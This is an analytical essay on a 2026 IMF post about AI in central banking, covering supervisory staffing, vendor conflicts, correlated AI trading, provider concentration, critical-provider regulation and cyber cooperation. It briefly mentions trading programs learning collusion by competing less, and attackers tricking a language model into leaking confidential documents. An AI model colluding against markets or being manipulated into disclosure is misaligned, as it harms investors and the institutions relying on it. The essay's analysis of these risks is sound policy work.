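In the 2024 survey, the two main barriers to AI were a shortage of skills and the need to deal with its risks. In The Star's *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns* (2026), Harish Natarajan of the World Bank says authorities in emerging markets often lack the data and skills to embed AI in their work. This supports Adrian's point about where expertise is scarcest.

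Pay is part of the reason central banks struggle to hire and keep skilled staff. According to Central Banking, risk management staff earn an average of $72,738 at central banks in high-income countries and $33,464 in upper-middle-income countries. Living costs explain some of the gap, but local prices may not matter to a data scientist who can work remotely for a foreign company. On average, more than a tenth of risk staff leave each year, and the rate tends to be higher at central banks in middle-income countries. Most central banks also have trouble hiring skilled cyber security staff.

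Bains and colleagues suggest internships in other departments, basic training for managers, technical training for specialists, and a recognised career path for data analysts so that they stay. They also recommend hiring data scientists, or having outside experts train staff until the authority has enough skills of its own. These measures are reasonable, but most take years.

The IMF advises an authority with few specialists to fill three roles first: a business owner, a data scientist who also prepares the data, and a software engineer who also monitors the finished system. This is probably the quickest way to get a working tool, but all three roles belong to the first line of defence. If only these people understand the tool, nobody in the risk function can challenge them, and the engineer who built the system also reports on whether it works. A small central bank that follows this advice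 needs outside help to review the tool even more than to build it.

### Which outside institutions could help?

Adrian suggests that supervisors consider using specialised external institutions to assess complex AI, but doesn't say which. There are at least three kinds, each with different strengths.

State AI testing institutes, such as the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, examine the most capable general models. They could, for example, help a central bank test whether an attacker can trick a language model into revealing confidential documents. They are less likely to recognize when the fit-and-proper tool has misread a candidate's employment history, because this requires knowledge of banking law and of how bankers describe themselves. Many emerging economies also have no such institute.

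Universities have experts in statistical testing who usually have nothing to sell. The Bundesbank's work on outliers with a German research centre shows that such a partnership can go well. But academics want to publish, while supervisory data are mostly secret. Bains and colleagues warn that significant privacy risks remain even after names are removed from the data. A central bank could give researchers artificial data instead, although a tool that does well on artificial forms may do badly on real ones. Academics may also be unavailable when a tool fails.

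In a shared centre, several authorities pool their specialists. The ECB's Virtual Lab, a cloud platform where the ECB and national supervisors can share data and work on joint projects, is a partial example. The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2024* (2024) calls on central banks to form a "community of practice" to share knowledge, data and AI tools. A shared centre is probably the most useful of the three options for smaller central banks, because its reviewers would understand supervision and many members could share the cost. Ten authorities that each need a tenth of a specialist's time could hire one jointly, which none of them could sensibly do alone.

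The difficulties are mostly legal and political. A country may not let foreigners see data on its banks, and the members have to agree on whose tool to work on first. A shared centre that both builds and reviews tools would also be checking its own work. It could avoid this by having one member's staff build a tool and another's review it.

Whichever outside institution the central bank chooses to review a tool, someone inside the bank has to decide whether the results are acceptable and answer for that decision. If the reviewer reports that the tool misses 15 percent of known problems, for example, that person needs to know enough to ask how the reviewer chose the test files.

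### When the adviser also sells the technology

A central bank with too few AI experts may ask its supplier which tool to buy, how to test it and whether it still works, because the companies that sell AI tools often know the most about them. The BIS risk managers warn that staff's lack of AI knowledge can increase a central bank's reliance on AI providers. This reliance is hard to reverse, because a central bank that leaves all the testing to its supplier never learns how to do it.

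This can cause harm even if the adviser is honest. A supplier testing its own questionnaire reader will naturally choose the kinds of forms it had in mind when building it, and could easily leave out scanned attachments. It also has little reason to point out that a simple checklist, which it doesn't sell, would do almost as well.

Consulting firms can have a second conflict of interest. A firm might help a commercial bank build its credit model and then advise the supervisor on a tool for examining such models. A good tool may expose mistakes in the firm's earlier work. The firm might also learn from the supervisor which weaknesses the tool can't detect, and this would be valuable to its other clients.

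A central bank can reduce these conflicts without giving up private expertise:

- It should hire one company to build a tool and another to review it, and pay the reviewer the same fee whatever the result.
- The contract should bar the reviewer from selling the central bank a replacement for a few years. Otherwise the reviewer has a reason to fail the tool.
- Advisers should disclose which regulated firms they work for.
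- The central bank should choose the test files itself and keep the test, so that its own staff can repeat it.

The last is the most important and the cheapest. A case officer who has read questionnaires for ten years can pick 20 difficult ones without understanding neural networks. But in a country with only two or three qualified companies, the ban on later sales could leave the central bank with nobody to hire, and a foreign university or shared centre would be a better reviewer.

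### Does AI relieve the shortage or make it worse?

AI can do some of the work that scarce specialists do. Bains and colleagues expect tools that write and correct code to help supervisors build AI systems faster, and teams can use ready-made models instead of training their own. Araujo and colleagues note that people without specialist training can use generative AI more easily than earlier techniques. For example, a supervisor who can't program can now ask in ordinary language for a search through 2,000 board minutes.

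But the BIS risk managers point out that expert review of AI output often adds a step to a process, and that acquiring and keeping specialised skills can be harder than continuing to rely on analysts. Global Relay's *BIS Report a call for action on central banking’s AI revolution* describes another BIS report, on AI and human capital, according to which AI could transform central banks' work, but they must first deal with significant staffing challenges.

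Both claims can be true because they are about different skills. The questionnaire tool saves case officers 1,200 hours of reading a year. Suppose it needs 300 hours from a data scientist to maintain it and 200 hours from a reviewer in the risk function. The central bank would save 700 hours overall. But while it can train case officers, it may not be able to hire specialists for the extra 500 hours. An authority in a rich country would probably welcome this exchange, while one with a single data scientist might have to give up another project.

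Better AI could reduce the 300 hours considerably, since much of maintenance is writing and testing code. It is less likely to eliminate the reviewer's 200 hours. A central bank could use a second model to check the first, and this may catch many mistakes, but a person still has to know whether the second model is reliable.

The effect on new staff may take longer to appear. Case officers learn to recognise a suspicious career history by reading hundreds of ordinary ones. If the tool does most of the reading, in ten years the authority could have nobody who can choose the difficult test files or do the work when the tool is off. Some central banks in the 2024 survey already have processes to prevent such a loss of knowledge. A simple one would be to have every new officer read their first 100 questionnaires without the tool. Each questionnaire would take two hours longer, so in a year with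 one recruit this would use 200 of the 1,200 hours the tool saves. The officer's notes would also provide new material for the next test.

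## Shared providers and similar trading models

Adrian's second priority, a better view of AI in the financial system, covers two dangers that are easy to confuse. One is concentration, where many institutions depend on the same few providers, so one failure affects them all. The other is correlation, where separate models act alike and can push a market in one direction even though none of them has failed.

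Reducing dependence on shared providers may do nothing about the risk from similar trading models, and vice versa. Funds with different suppliers could all sell at the same time if their models were trained on the same price history. An outage at a shared cloud service could disrupt many funds at once, even if their models usually make different trades.

### Why similar orders don't cancel out

Take a market with N trading models. Each model's order changes from day to day, sometimes a purchase and sometimes a sale, and all the models have the same spread (standard deviation). The correlation r shows how closely any two of them move together, from 0 for unrelated orders to 1 for orders that always move in step. The spread of the average order is then:

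spread of one model × √((1 + (N − 1) × r) / N)

The table gives the result as a multiple of one model's spread.

| Number of models | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

When 100 models trade independently, most of their purchases and sales cancel out, and their average order varies only a tenth as much as a single model's. If their orders have a correlation of 0.3, the average varies more than half as much as a single model's, and adding more models barely reduces that variation. If each model's order has a standard deviation of $10 million, the combined order has a standard deviation of $100 million in the first case and about $554 million in the second.

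*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) uses the same mathematics and calls the part that never averages out a "floor". *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) similarly finds that adding more AI agents built on one shared model does not remove the risk they have in common. Nagaraj and Lee work at the US Federal Reserve but write in a personal capacity, and they describe their numbers as illustrative.

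The formula shows how far orders pile up, but a pile-up isn't always bad. If the models are right that a share is too cheap, the price corrects faster when traders buy it together. The formula also treats r as fixed, but in practice r could be 0.1 in an ordinary month and 0.6 in a panic.

### What the IMF found in 2024

Adrian's remark that some AI-based funds adjust their holdings much faster than traditional ones matches evidence in the IMF's October 2024 *Global Financial Stability Report*. The report found that exchange-traded funds (ETFs, whose shares trade like those of a company) that use AI to choose their holdings had significantly higher turnover than other ETFs, and that three of them traded more during the market turmoil of March 2020.

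This evidence was weak even then. AI-driven ETFs managed less than $1 billion in total, a tiny part of the market. A footnote in the same chapter cites a 2022 study by Chen and Ren, which found that AI-powered mutual funds had lower turnover than funds run by people. High turnover also doesn't show that funds' trades are correlated, since a fund can trade constantly and still take the opposite side from its rivals.

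The IMF also studied how US share prices reacted when the Federal Reserve published the minutes of its interest-rate meetings. It compared releases before and after the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind today's language models. In the later period, the price move in the first 45 seconds tended to be a better guide to where prices stood after 15 minutes. This is consistent with traders now using machines to read the minutes, but each period had only 15 usable releases, and traders can't have been using such models widely as soon as the paper came out.

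The chapter's evidence on what happens when algorithms stop trading is more worrying. Firms often program them to cut risk or shut down when prices behave in unfamiliar ways. In a survey of 15 Dutch energy traders, 14 had limits on position size and 13 had limits on prices. Each limit protects the firm that sets it, but if many firms reach similar limits at once, sellers are left without buyers.

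The IMF judged in 2024 that the risks from AI in capital markets appeared contained overall, but the market participants it consulted named herding and market concentration among the main dangers.

A later staff note, *Regulatory Considerations Regarding Accelerated Use of AI in Securities Markets* (Lim, Singh and Stobo, 2025), describes two other ways models can come to act alike. One is shared data. The note cites a survey in which 64 percent of investment professionals used alternative data, such as satellite images and social media posts, and nearly half of this data came from open sources. Two funds with different models may therefore be using the same data. The other is learned collusion, in which trading programs that don't communicate learn that they all earn more by competing less.

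Lim and colleagues also cite Knight Capital, whose faulty trading software sent millions of wrong orders in 2012 and cost the firm $440 million in 45 minutes. A good test might have caught that malfunction, which was confined to one firm's software. Adrian expects future crashes to come less from such errors. Testing each firm's software separately wouldn't reveal the risk of a crash that happens while all the software is working correctly.

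### Do AI traders herd more than people?

Economists use "herding" narrowly, to mean that an investor ignores private information and copies others. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, tested for this by repeating an experiment first run with 32 finance professionals, using four language models in their place. Each trader received a private signal about an asset's value, saw the earlier trades and decided what to do.

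The models followed their own information in 61 to 97 percent of decisions, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with 46 to 51 percent for the professionals. They disregarded their own information because of other people's trades in 0 to 9 percent of decisions, compared with about 20 percent for the professionals. When the models did this, they usually traded against the crowd. They still tended not to herd when given instructions on how to maximise profit, which sometimes means following others.

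Other experiments also contradict the IMF's worry. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) put language models into a type of market known for producing bubbles among human traders. The models mostly traded close to the asset's true value, and any bubbles were small.

But models can act alike without copying each other. In del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes's *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (2025), language models differed less from one another than people did. Hansen and Lee found a striking shared quirk. They labelled the signals with colours, and when red meant that the asset was probably valuable and green that it probably wasn't, the models made very few rational decisions. A thousand agents with that quirk would make the same mistake at the same time, and none of them would be herding in the economists' sense. Hansen and Lee say that they didn't study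 the effect of many firms using the same model. (Lee is also a co-author of the paper with Nagaraj, so the reassuring result and the alarming one come partly from the same economist.)

Ross and colleagues tested this directly. They gave seven language models 64 market scenarios and removed the part of each model's orders that responded to a gap between price and true value. The rest of the orders were still correlated across models. Their variance was 0.021 for a single model, and averaging over any number of models could not reduce it below 0.010, which implies a correlation of nearly 0.5. More capable models were more alike, but sharing a provider made no significant difference.

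In the simulated market, the models' similarity helped at first. The price stayed closer to the asset's true value as language models replaced more of the random traders. Every model then received the same eight comments claiming that the asset's stated value was 25 to 30 percent too high. When language models did all the trading, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times its level in a market of random traders. One model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, traded in the right direction only 42 percent of the time.

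These are laboratory results with one asset and artificial news, and the seven models form only 21 overlapping pairs. The results are too limited to show that a mix of providers never helps. The finding about false commentary is more convincing, because a shared input would mislead even very different models.

ChatGPT outages provide some evidence from a real market. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (Xiaoxue He, 2026) compares each of 21 outages during US trading hours in 2023 and 2024 with the same times of day over the previous five trading days. While ChatGPT was down, private investors traded 5.6 percent less. Share prices also moved together less, with the main common pattern explaining 11.4 percent of their movements instead of 17.0 percent. The part of volatility shared by the whole market fell by 27.5 percent.

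This suggests that a popular chatbot makes small investors act more alike, although they aren't watching each other. The data don't show what anyone asked ChatGPT or which accounts used it, so the evidence for the link is indirect. The study also provides little evidence about professional funds, which can give their models private data and different instructions.

Together, the experiments suggest that AI traders copy each other less than people do but act more alike. Bubbles that grow because investors chase a trend may therefore become rarer, while sudden moves after a misleading headline, which are closer to Adrian's concern, may become more common.

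### What monitoring and stress tests would have to capture

A supervisor can't measure correlation by inspecting one firm at a time. *Liquidity-Based Audit of Algorithmic Trading Strategies* (2026) contains a mathematical example in which every trading program passes its own audit while the market as a whole becomes ever more fragile, because all the programs respond to the same few factors. Useful monitoring would need at least the following from each large firm:

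- which model it uses, in which version, and who supplies it;
- which data and news feeds the model reads;
- how much money follows the model's advice, and how quickly;
- at what losses or price moves the model sells or shuts down.

The version matters because, as Ren, Zhang and colleagues warn in *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), the model a firm tested may not be the one now running. None of the studies of AI trading agents they surveyed recorded everything needed to reconstruct a single decision. Supervisors can't assume that firms keep such records if the researchers who build these agents don't.

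Past trades are also an incomplete guide to how similar trading models are. *Algorithmic Intermediation and the International Transmission of U.S. Monetary Policy* (2026) reports Qiu and Han's argument that models which represent the market in similar ways can look diverse in calm times but have little room to diverge under stress. *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets* (2026) therefore distinguishes between models whose forecasts happen to agree and models that interpret the market through the same features. Comparing past orders would reveal only the first kind of similarity.

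A supervisor could learn more by sending the same invented scenarios to several firms and comparing their models' answers, as Ross and colleagues did with seven models. Firms wouldn't have to hand over their models. The scenarios should include a false news story, since similar models did the most damage in that case.

Stress tests usually start from a given fall in prices and leave out the effect of the firms' own selling. If bad news lowers prices by 2 percent, and each 1 percent fall triggers sales that lower prices by another 0.5 percent, the total fall is 2 + 1 + 0.5 and so on, or 4 percent. If similar models lead firms to sell more heavily, so that each 1 percent fall triggers another 0.9 percent, the same news leads to a total fall of 20 percent. A test that included only the first 2 percent would give the same result for both markets.

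Speed also matters, because a pension fund willing to buy at 5 percent below yesterday's price may need two days to decide, which is too late if the selling is over in ten minutes. In *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability*, a speech given three weeks before the blog post, Adrian (2026) worried that fast automated trading could spread to less liquid markets, where circuit breakers and similar safeguards may not work as well.

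Tests should also let AI systems respond to one another. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) ran seven leading models through simulated bank runs and debt renewals, and coordination sometimes failed with every model. The arrangements that helped secured broad commitments before a run could become self-reinforcing, though they worked much better for some models than for others. A bank's AI that acts sensibly on its own could therefore still join a run.

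Correlated selling may start outside the firms that supervisors know best. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) models a wave of selling by ordinary savers whose advice comes from agents built on a few language models. A survey of banks' own models would miss this wave because no bank would have placed a risky trade.

### Forty banks and one provider

The risk from concentration has to be calculated differently. The table compares three ways for 40 banks to buy the same service, assuming each bank has a 1 percent chance of an outage on any given day. That rate is high for a real provider, but it keeps the numbers simple.

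| | 40 separate providers | 4 providers with 10 banks each | 1 provider for all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average number of banks down per day | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Chance that at least one bank is down | 33% | 3.9% | 1% |
| Chance that at least ten are down | Almost zero | 3.9% | 1% |
| Chance that all 40 are down | Almost zero | 1 in 100 million | 1% |

The average is the same in every column, and a bank looking only at its own record would see no difference. With a single provider, there are fewer days on which anything goes wrong, but all 40 banks would be down together on three or four days a year. With separate providers, five or more would be down together on only about one day in 20,000.

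An outage that stops 40 banks at once does far more harm than 40 outages on different days that each stop one bank. When one bank's payment system fails, customers can use a card from another bank, and other banks can lend it cash for the day. Neither is possible if every bank's system is down.

Researchers at Singapore Management University found that trading volume fell by roughly 10 percent of its average level during ChatGPT outages, according to the university. Earlier research found a drop of 3 to 7 percent on the first full day of a power cut affecting 0.5 percent of US electricity customers. The market evidently depended on one company's service before any supervisor had listed it as critical, although a few hours of lower trading volume isn't a crisis.

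### Mapping, minimum standards and contingency plans

Adrian recommends three measures against concentration. Dependency mapping comes first, because many of the suppliers that banks share are hidden behind other suppliers. In this invented example, three banks have no direct supplier in common.

| Bank | Direct supplier | Model the supplier uses | Cloud the model runs on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
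| A | Fraud-detection company | Model X | Cloud 1 |
| B | Customer-service company | Model X | Cloud 1 |
| C | Cloud 1, for its own small model | Its own | Cloud 1 |

If each bank reports only its direct suppliers, the supervisor sees three separate companies. Requiring banks to report their suppliers' own providers as well would show that two of the three companies rely on Model X and all three rely on Cloud 1. The map should also show what each service is for and how long it would take to replace, because losing the tool that approves payments could stop the bank within minutes, while losing one that summarises meetings would be a nuisance.

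In 2024 the IMF recommended that authorities ask financial institutions to make such maps regularly, covering data and models as well as computer systems. It noted that existing rules required firms to assess the combined effects of their models but not their shared dependence on data. A map goes out of date quickly because a supplier can change the model behind its product without changing the contract.

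Minimum standards set how resilient important providers must be. For example, a standard could set a maximum time for restoring a service and require tests of the backup system. AI needs at least one standard that data storage doesn't, requiring providers to give notice before they change or retire a model. Files stay the same when a bank moves them to a new cloud, but a new model gives different answers, so the bank has to validate the tool again.

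Each of the 40 banks might have a reasonable contingency plan to switch to a second provider if its first one fails. But if they all choose the same second provider and it has room for only ten new customers, 30 of the plans will fail when they are needed. Only someone who can see all 40 plans will notice this, which is why Adrian asks for system-wide planning. The authorities would also have to decide in advance which services get capacity first, and payment services should probably come before chatbots.

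### The EU and UK rules on critical providers

The European Union and the United Kingdom already oversee some providers directly. Adrian says the ECB and the Bank of England have extended their frameworks to cover outside providers, including AI and cloud companies.

Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), financial firms keep registers of their technology contracts. The EU's three supervisory authorities (for banking, insurance and securities markets) used these registers to identify the critical providers, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). This is the kind of dependency mapping Adrian wants, at least for direct contracts. On 18 November 2025 the authorities published a list of 19 companies. According to Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025), it includes large cloud services, data centres, network operators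 and suppliers of financial software. The criteria for listing a provider include how much damage a large failure would do and the importance of the firms that rely on it.

Direct oversight began in 2026. According to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*, each provider gets a lead overseer and a joint examination team, and must accept yearly risk analyses, reporting duties and on-site inspections. The authorities planned to start with about 30 supervisors, not counting staff from national authorities. That is fewer than two per listed provider, and some of the providers are among the world's largest technology companies.

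In the United Kingdom, the Treasury decides which providers are critical, usually on the regulators' recommendation. The first four were companies from the Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle groups. The Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) began overseeing them on 13 July 2026, ten days before Adrian's post, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*. These providers must manage risks to their critical services and keep regulators and customers informed during major incidents. They must also submit a yearly self-assessment, according to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*. The Treasury expects to add more companies over time.

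In both systems, regulators' oversight of providers is an additional safeguard. Banks remain responsible for choosing and checking their suppliers, and for any bad contracts they sign.

The UK's first list of critical third parties doesn't include any company whose main business is developing AI models, although Google and Microsoft sell AI models as well as computing power. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* reports that the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the government in January 2026 to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. The IMF had advised authorities in 2024 to define critical providers broadly enough to include widely used AI models.

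These rules are about resilience, so they mainly address concentration. Even if a provider passed every inspection and never had an outage, its model could still give a thousand investors the same bad advice.

### Central banks as customers

Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that critical third parties "can introduce new forms of systemic risk". She was referring to their role in financial institutions, but a central bank that rents the same services is exposed to the same failures. If its market monitoring runs on the cloud that the banks use, an outage could leave it unable to monitor the market while it is trying to manage the disruption. The UK regime wouldn't necessarily protect it, because oversight covers only the services that providers supply to UK financial firms.

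Adrian lists geopolitical disruption alongside technical faults and cyberattacks. The post doesn't mention an example from a few weeks earlier. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), the US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which were restored on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request.

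A standard for recovery times would not have helped, because no server had failed. A second supplier might not have helped either. Using both Anthropic and OpenAI protects a central bank against a technical fault at one of them, but both are American, so the US government can restrict both. A central bank outside the United States has little influence over such a decision.

The effect of a 19-day withdrawal would depend on the tool. The licensing department in the earlier example handles 600 questionnaires a year, or about 31 in 19 days. Reading those without the tool would take about 62 extra hours, which a few case officers could manage. A tool that scans market data every minute has no manual substitute, and in a crisis the authority could not wait for its return.

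A central bank could prepare in three fairly cheap ways. It could list each supplier's underlying model, cloud and home country in its inventory of AI tools. It could keep a second model ready for important tools, tested on the same files as the first. And it could run the most important tools on its own computers with an open-weight model, which no supplier can switch off remotely. The BIS's retrained open models show that this is technically possible, but a small central bank may not have the staff to maintain one.

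In the June speech, Adrian said that the most sophisticated firms are better able to defend themselves, partly because they have access to the most capable "frontier" models, while attackers often look for the weakest link. A central bank without such access could be supervising banks that have better tools than it does.

### Can a list of approved providers make things worse?

Adrian warns authorities against favouring a short list of suppliers, though he doesn't name a country that has done this. If a supervisor publishes five names, a bank's compliance officer gains nothing by proposing a sixth, because choosing an unknown provider that fails may end the officer's career, while choosing an approved one that fails is forgivable.

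A list of providers can look like an endorsement even when it isn't a list of approvals. The FCA points out that designating a provider as critical is not the same as authorising it, presumably because customers could confuse the two. In the EU, a provider that isn't on the critical list may apply to join it, according to PayTechLaw. A company is unlikely to volunteer for inspections unless it expects the status to be good for business.

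The case for known suppliers is also strong. A small bank can't properly examine a cloud company or a language model, and 40 banks examining the same provider separately would waste scarce experts' time. Known suppliers may also be better. If the shared provider in the earlier example cut the daily risk of an outage from 1 percent to 0.25 percent, the average number of banks down on a given day would fall from 0.4 to 0.1. Choosing that provider would make sense for each bank, but the supervisor would still have reason to worry because all 40 would be down together about one day a year.

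Longer lists of providers reduce concentration more than they reduce correlation. Moving from one provider to four makes a total outage extremely unlikely, provided the four don't share a cloud. But if Ross and colleagues are right that capable models resemble each other whoever makes them, four providers' models may still give much the same trading advice. Nagaraj and Lee want authorities to limit dependence on any single model before problems occur. That would reduce the damage from one model's flaws, but it wouldn't remove errors that all the leading models share or that come from the news they all use.

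A supervisor can keep most of the benefit of known suppliers without publishing a list of preferred ones. It could publish the tests that a provider must pass and let any company take them, including small and local ones. Banks could share the results to avoid repeating the work. The supervisor could also set a warning level, for example when one provider supports more than a third of the country's payment services, and then ask the largest users for a tested exit plan. Forcing them to leave at once would be a mistake, since a hurried move to a worse provider could itself cause an outage.

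## International cooperation on resilience and cyber defence

Adrian's third priority is deeper international cooperation on operational resilience and cyber defence, because a central bank can map the suppliers its country's banks share but can't repair software written abroad or follow an intruder through another country's networks. Cooperation can range from steps that require almost nothing of a country to ones that require a lot of trust, and Adrian doesn't say how far countries should go.

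Much of the subject concerns vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an intruder can exploit. A patch is an update that removes such a flaw.

### Five forms of cooperation

The table runs from the least demanding form to the most demanding. The order and the placing of Adrian's requests are interpretations.

| Form | Example | What a country gives up | Adrian's requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
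| Sharing threat information | One central bank warns others of a flaw in a payment program | Some secrecy | Share more information on threats and defences |
| Joint exercises | Several countries rehearse their response to the same imagined attack | Staff time, and perhaps some pride | Run system-wide exercises with AI-enabled scenarios |
| Common standards | Countries agree how quickly banks must install urgent patches | Freedom to set its own rules | Strengthen expectations for cyber resilience; set minimum resilience standards for key providers |
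| Mutual help in an attack | One country lends another technicians or a backup system | Staff, money and access to sensitive systems | None |
| Shared access to defensive AI | A country with the best models lets others use them, or checks their software for them | Control over a technology with military uses | None |

Adrian also asks authorities to invest in defensive AI, but a central bank can buy a tool for itself without cooperating with anyone. The other requests also fit only loosely under international cooperation, because a country could exchange information with its own banks, run a national exercise and tighten its own rules without contacting another government.

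### Why one country's flaw is everyone's problem

The IMF made its fullest case for cooperation three weeks before the post, in *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026). The paper argues that the main danger to finance comes from the scale of AI-enabled attacks more than from new kinds of attack. Banks in different countries run the same operating systems, cloud services and open-source programs, so an attacker who finds a flaw in one of these can use it against all the banks that use it.

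Trouble can also spread between banks. If one bank can't send payments, the banks waiting for its money may run short of cash, even if their own software is sound. Adrian and colleagues cite a 2025 outage of the euro area's TARGET payment services and a 2023 technical fault at the Bank of England as evidence that operational failures can spill into core markets. These are reasonable examples of spillover, but they don't show how likely an attack is to cause it.

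AI also leaves less time to respond. Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026) count the critical software flaws published in a US government database in *A Mythos moment?*, a BIS bulletin. These averaged about seven a day in 2018–21, ten in 2022–25 and almost 20 after 1 April 2026. Part of the increase comes from a larger software industry and more people looking for flaws. Defenders can fix published flaws, but they often don't. In *When machines attack*, Crisanto, Currat and Yong (2026) cite a finding that organisations fully fixed only 26 percent of the critical flaws on an official US list in 2025, down from 38 percent a year earlier.

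The security company CrowdStrike reports that in 2025 intruders took an average of 29 minutes to get from the first computer they entered to others on the same network. Adrian and colleagues call this a 65 percent reduction in a year, while Crisanto and colleagues call it a 65 percent increase in speed, which would mean that the time fell by about 40 percent, from roughly 48 minutes. Either way, half an hour is too short for one central bank to warn another by official letter.

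The economic argument for cooperation is that nobody gains enough by acting alone. Aldasoro and colleagues point out that a firm that finds and reports a flaw gets only part of the benefit, so firms probably do too little of it. The same reasoning applies to countries. Suppose 20 countries use the same payment program, and finding and fixing its worst flaw would cost $3 million but spare each country an expected loss of $500,000. No country would spend $3 million to save $500,000, but together they would save $10 million, and splitting the cost equally would come to $150,000 each.

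This is a good argument for cooperating on shared software, but a weaker one for cooperating on everything else. Crisanto and colleagues note that weak login controls and known but unpatched flaws are still the leading causes of breaches. A country can do a lot about both without foreign help.

### Reasons for holding back

The most practical objection is the need for secrecy, because sharing the details of a flaw before a patch exists increases the number of people who could misuse them. Crisanto and colleagues report that more than 99 percent of the flaws found by Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model from Anthropic, had not yet been patched, which limited what Anthropic could disclose.

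The risk of a leak grows quickly with the number of recipients, for example if a country warns one authority in each of several jurisdictions and each has a 1 percent chance of leaking the details.

| Recipients of the warning | Chance of at least one leak |
| --- | --- |
| 7, as in the Group of Seven | 7% |
| 24, the number of jurisdictions in the Financial Stability Board | 21% |
| 191, the IMF's membership | 85% |

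Starting with a small group is therefore sensible, but every country left out has the same flaw in its software. One compromise would be to give a few authorities the details and tell the rest only which product to watch and when to expect the patch.

National security makes international cooperation harder. Intelligence agencies often hold the most useful information about attackers, and they may not let a central bank pass it on. A government may also want to keep a flaw secret so that its own agencies can use it. Aldasoro and colleagues accept that geopolitics can limit the exchange of threat intelligence. They also mention that the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, jointly called for faster patching. Countries that already trust each other with secrets can cooperate most easily.

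Countries with less capacity gain less from shared warnings. An authority with one security specialist may not be able to act on a warning, and has few discoveries of its own to offer in return. Many finance ministries in rich countries would probably then see cooperation as charity, which would be short-sighted if their countries' banks have branches or payment links in the poorer country.

Free riding is a problem mainly when the work is expensive. In the payment program example, each of the 20 countries would do best if the other 19 paid to fix the flaw, but if too many wait for others to pay, nobody fixes it. Passing on a warning costs much less than finding the flaw, so a country has less reason to leave the warning to others.

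These objections are all weak against joint exercises, which can use invented banks and flaws. They are strongest against mutual help and shared access to AI, the two forms of cooperation that Adrian doesn't ask for.

### What the IMF advised in May and June

The IMF's *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (2026) appeared on 7 May, a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic withheld the model from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. The IMF warned that extreme losses from cyber incidents could strain banks' funding, raise doubts about their solvency and disrupt markets.

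The IMF saw two buffers against cyberattacks but expected both to erode: few people had access to the most capable models, and specialised financial software was harder to target than open-source programs. Because some attacks will succeed, it wanted supervisors to look beyond prevention and check that firms can stop a breach from spreading and recover quickly. It also called for more information sharing across borders and more help for emerging and developing economies, where attackers may expect weaker defences.

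The June note by Adrian and colleagues develops this into seven actions for national authorities:

- include AI-enabled attacks in the monitoring of financial stability;
- strengthen the oversight of AI and cloud providers;
- plan together with other sectors that finance depends on, such as energy and telecommunications;
- extend cyber exercises to the effects on funding and markets;
- require prompt reports of cyber incidents, in a form that is consistent across countries;
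- coordinate internationally on AI governance, including the safety testing of models;
- give supervisors and firms enough money and skilled staff.

Only the action on AI governance is mainly international, though consistent reporting would also help countries compare incidents. The advice on exercises is probably the most useful for a central bank. If an exercise ends when technicians restore a bank's systems, participants could overlook that the bank ran out of cash hours earlier. Including the cash shortage would require the technicians and the staff who lend to banks to rehearse together.

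The note also qualifies the IMF's earlier point about specialised software. Emerging economies rely more on small vendors for custom financial software, and these vendors can take longer to issue patches. The software may be harder to attack at first but stay vulnerable for longer. Adrian and colleagues warn of a widening "global security divide", because countries with fewer specialists use much of the same infrastructure as rich ones but have less access to the best defensive tools.

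Adrian's July post adds little to this analysis. Its passage on cyber threats omits incident reporting, coordination with other sectors and the problems of poorer countries. Its condition that defensive AI should operate "within clear guardrails" resembles the June note, which pairs such tools with human oversight and technical safeguards. The post's main contribution is to discuss cyber defence alongside trading, suppliers and SupTech, which may bring the subject to governors who would not read a technical note on cybersecurity.

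Adrian doesn't say what the guardrails should be. One sensible rule would let a defensive tool disconnect an infected laptop immediately but require a named official to approve disconnecting the national payment system. The official would need a deputy at night, because attacks can happen at any hour.

### The survey behind the post

Adrian doesn't name the BIS survey behind the statement that most central banks use or plan to use generative AI for cyber defence. It is very probably the survey by Aldasoro, Doerr and colleagues (2024) in *Generative artificial intelligence and cyber security in central banking*, whose abstract makes almost the same claim. They surveyed a BIS group of central banks' chief information security officers in January 2024 and received 32 responses. Of the respondents, 71 percent reported already using generative AI, and another 26 percent planned to do so within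 one or two years.

The survey was two and a half years old when Adrian cited it, and it gives weaker support than the post suggests. According to a footnote, the figures come from the question "Are you currently using AI systems in your organisation?" The question doesn't mention generative AI or cyber defence, so a central bank that used machine learning only to forecast inflation could truthfully have answered yes. The more recent SEACEN Centre survey, which covered cybersecurity, found much lower use.

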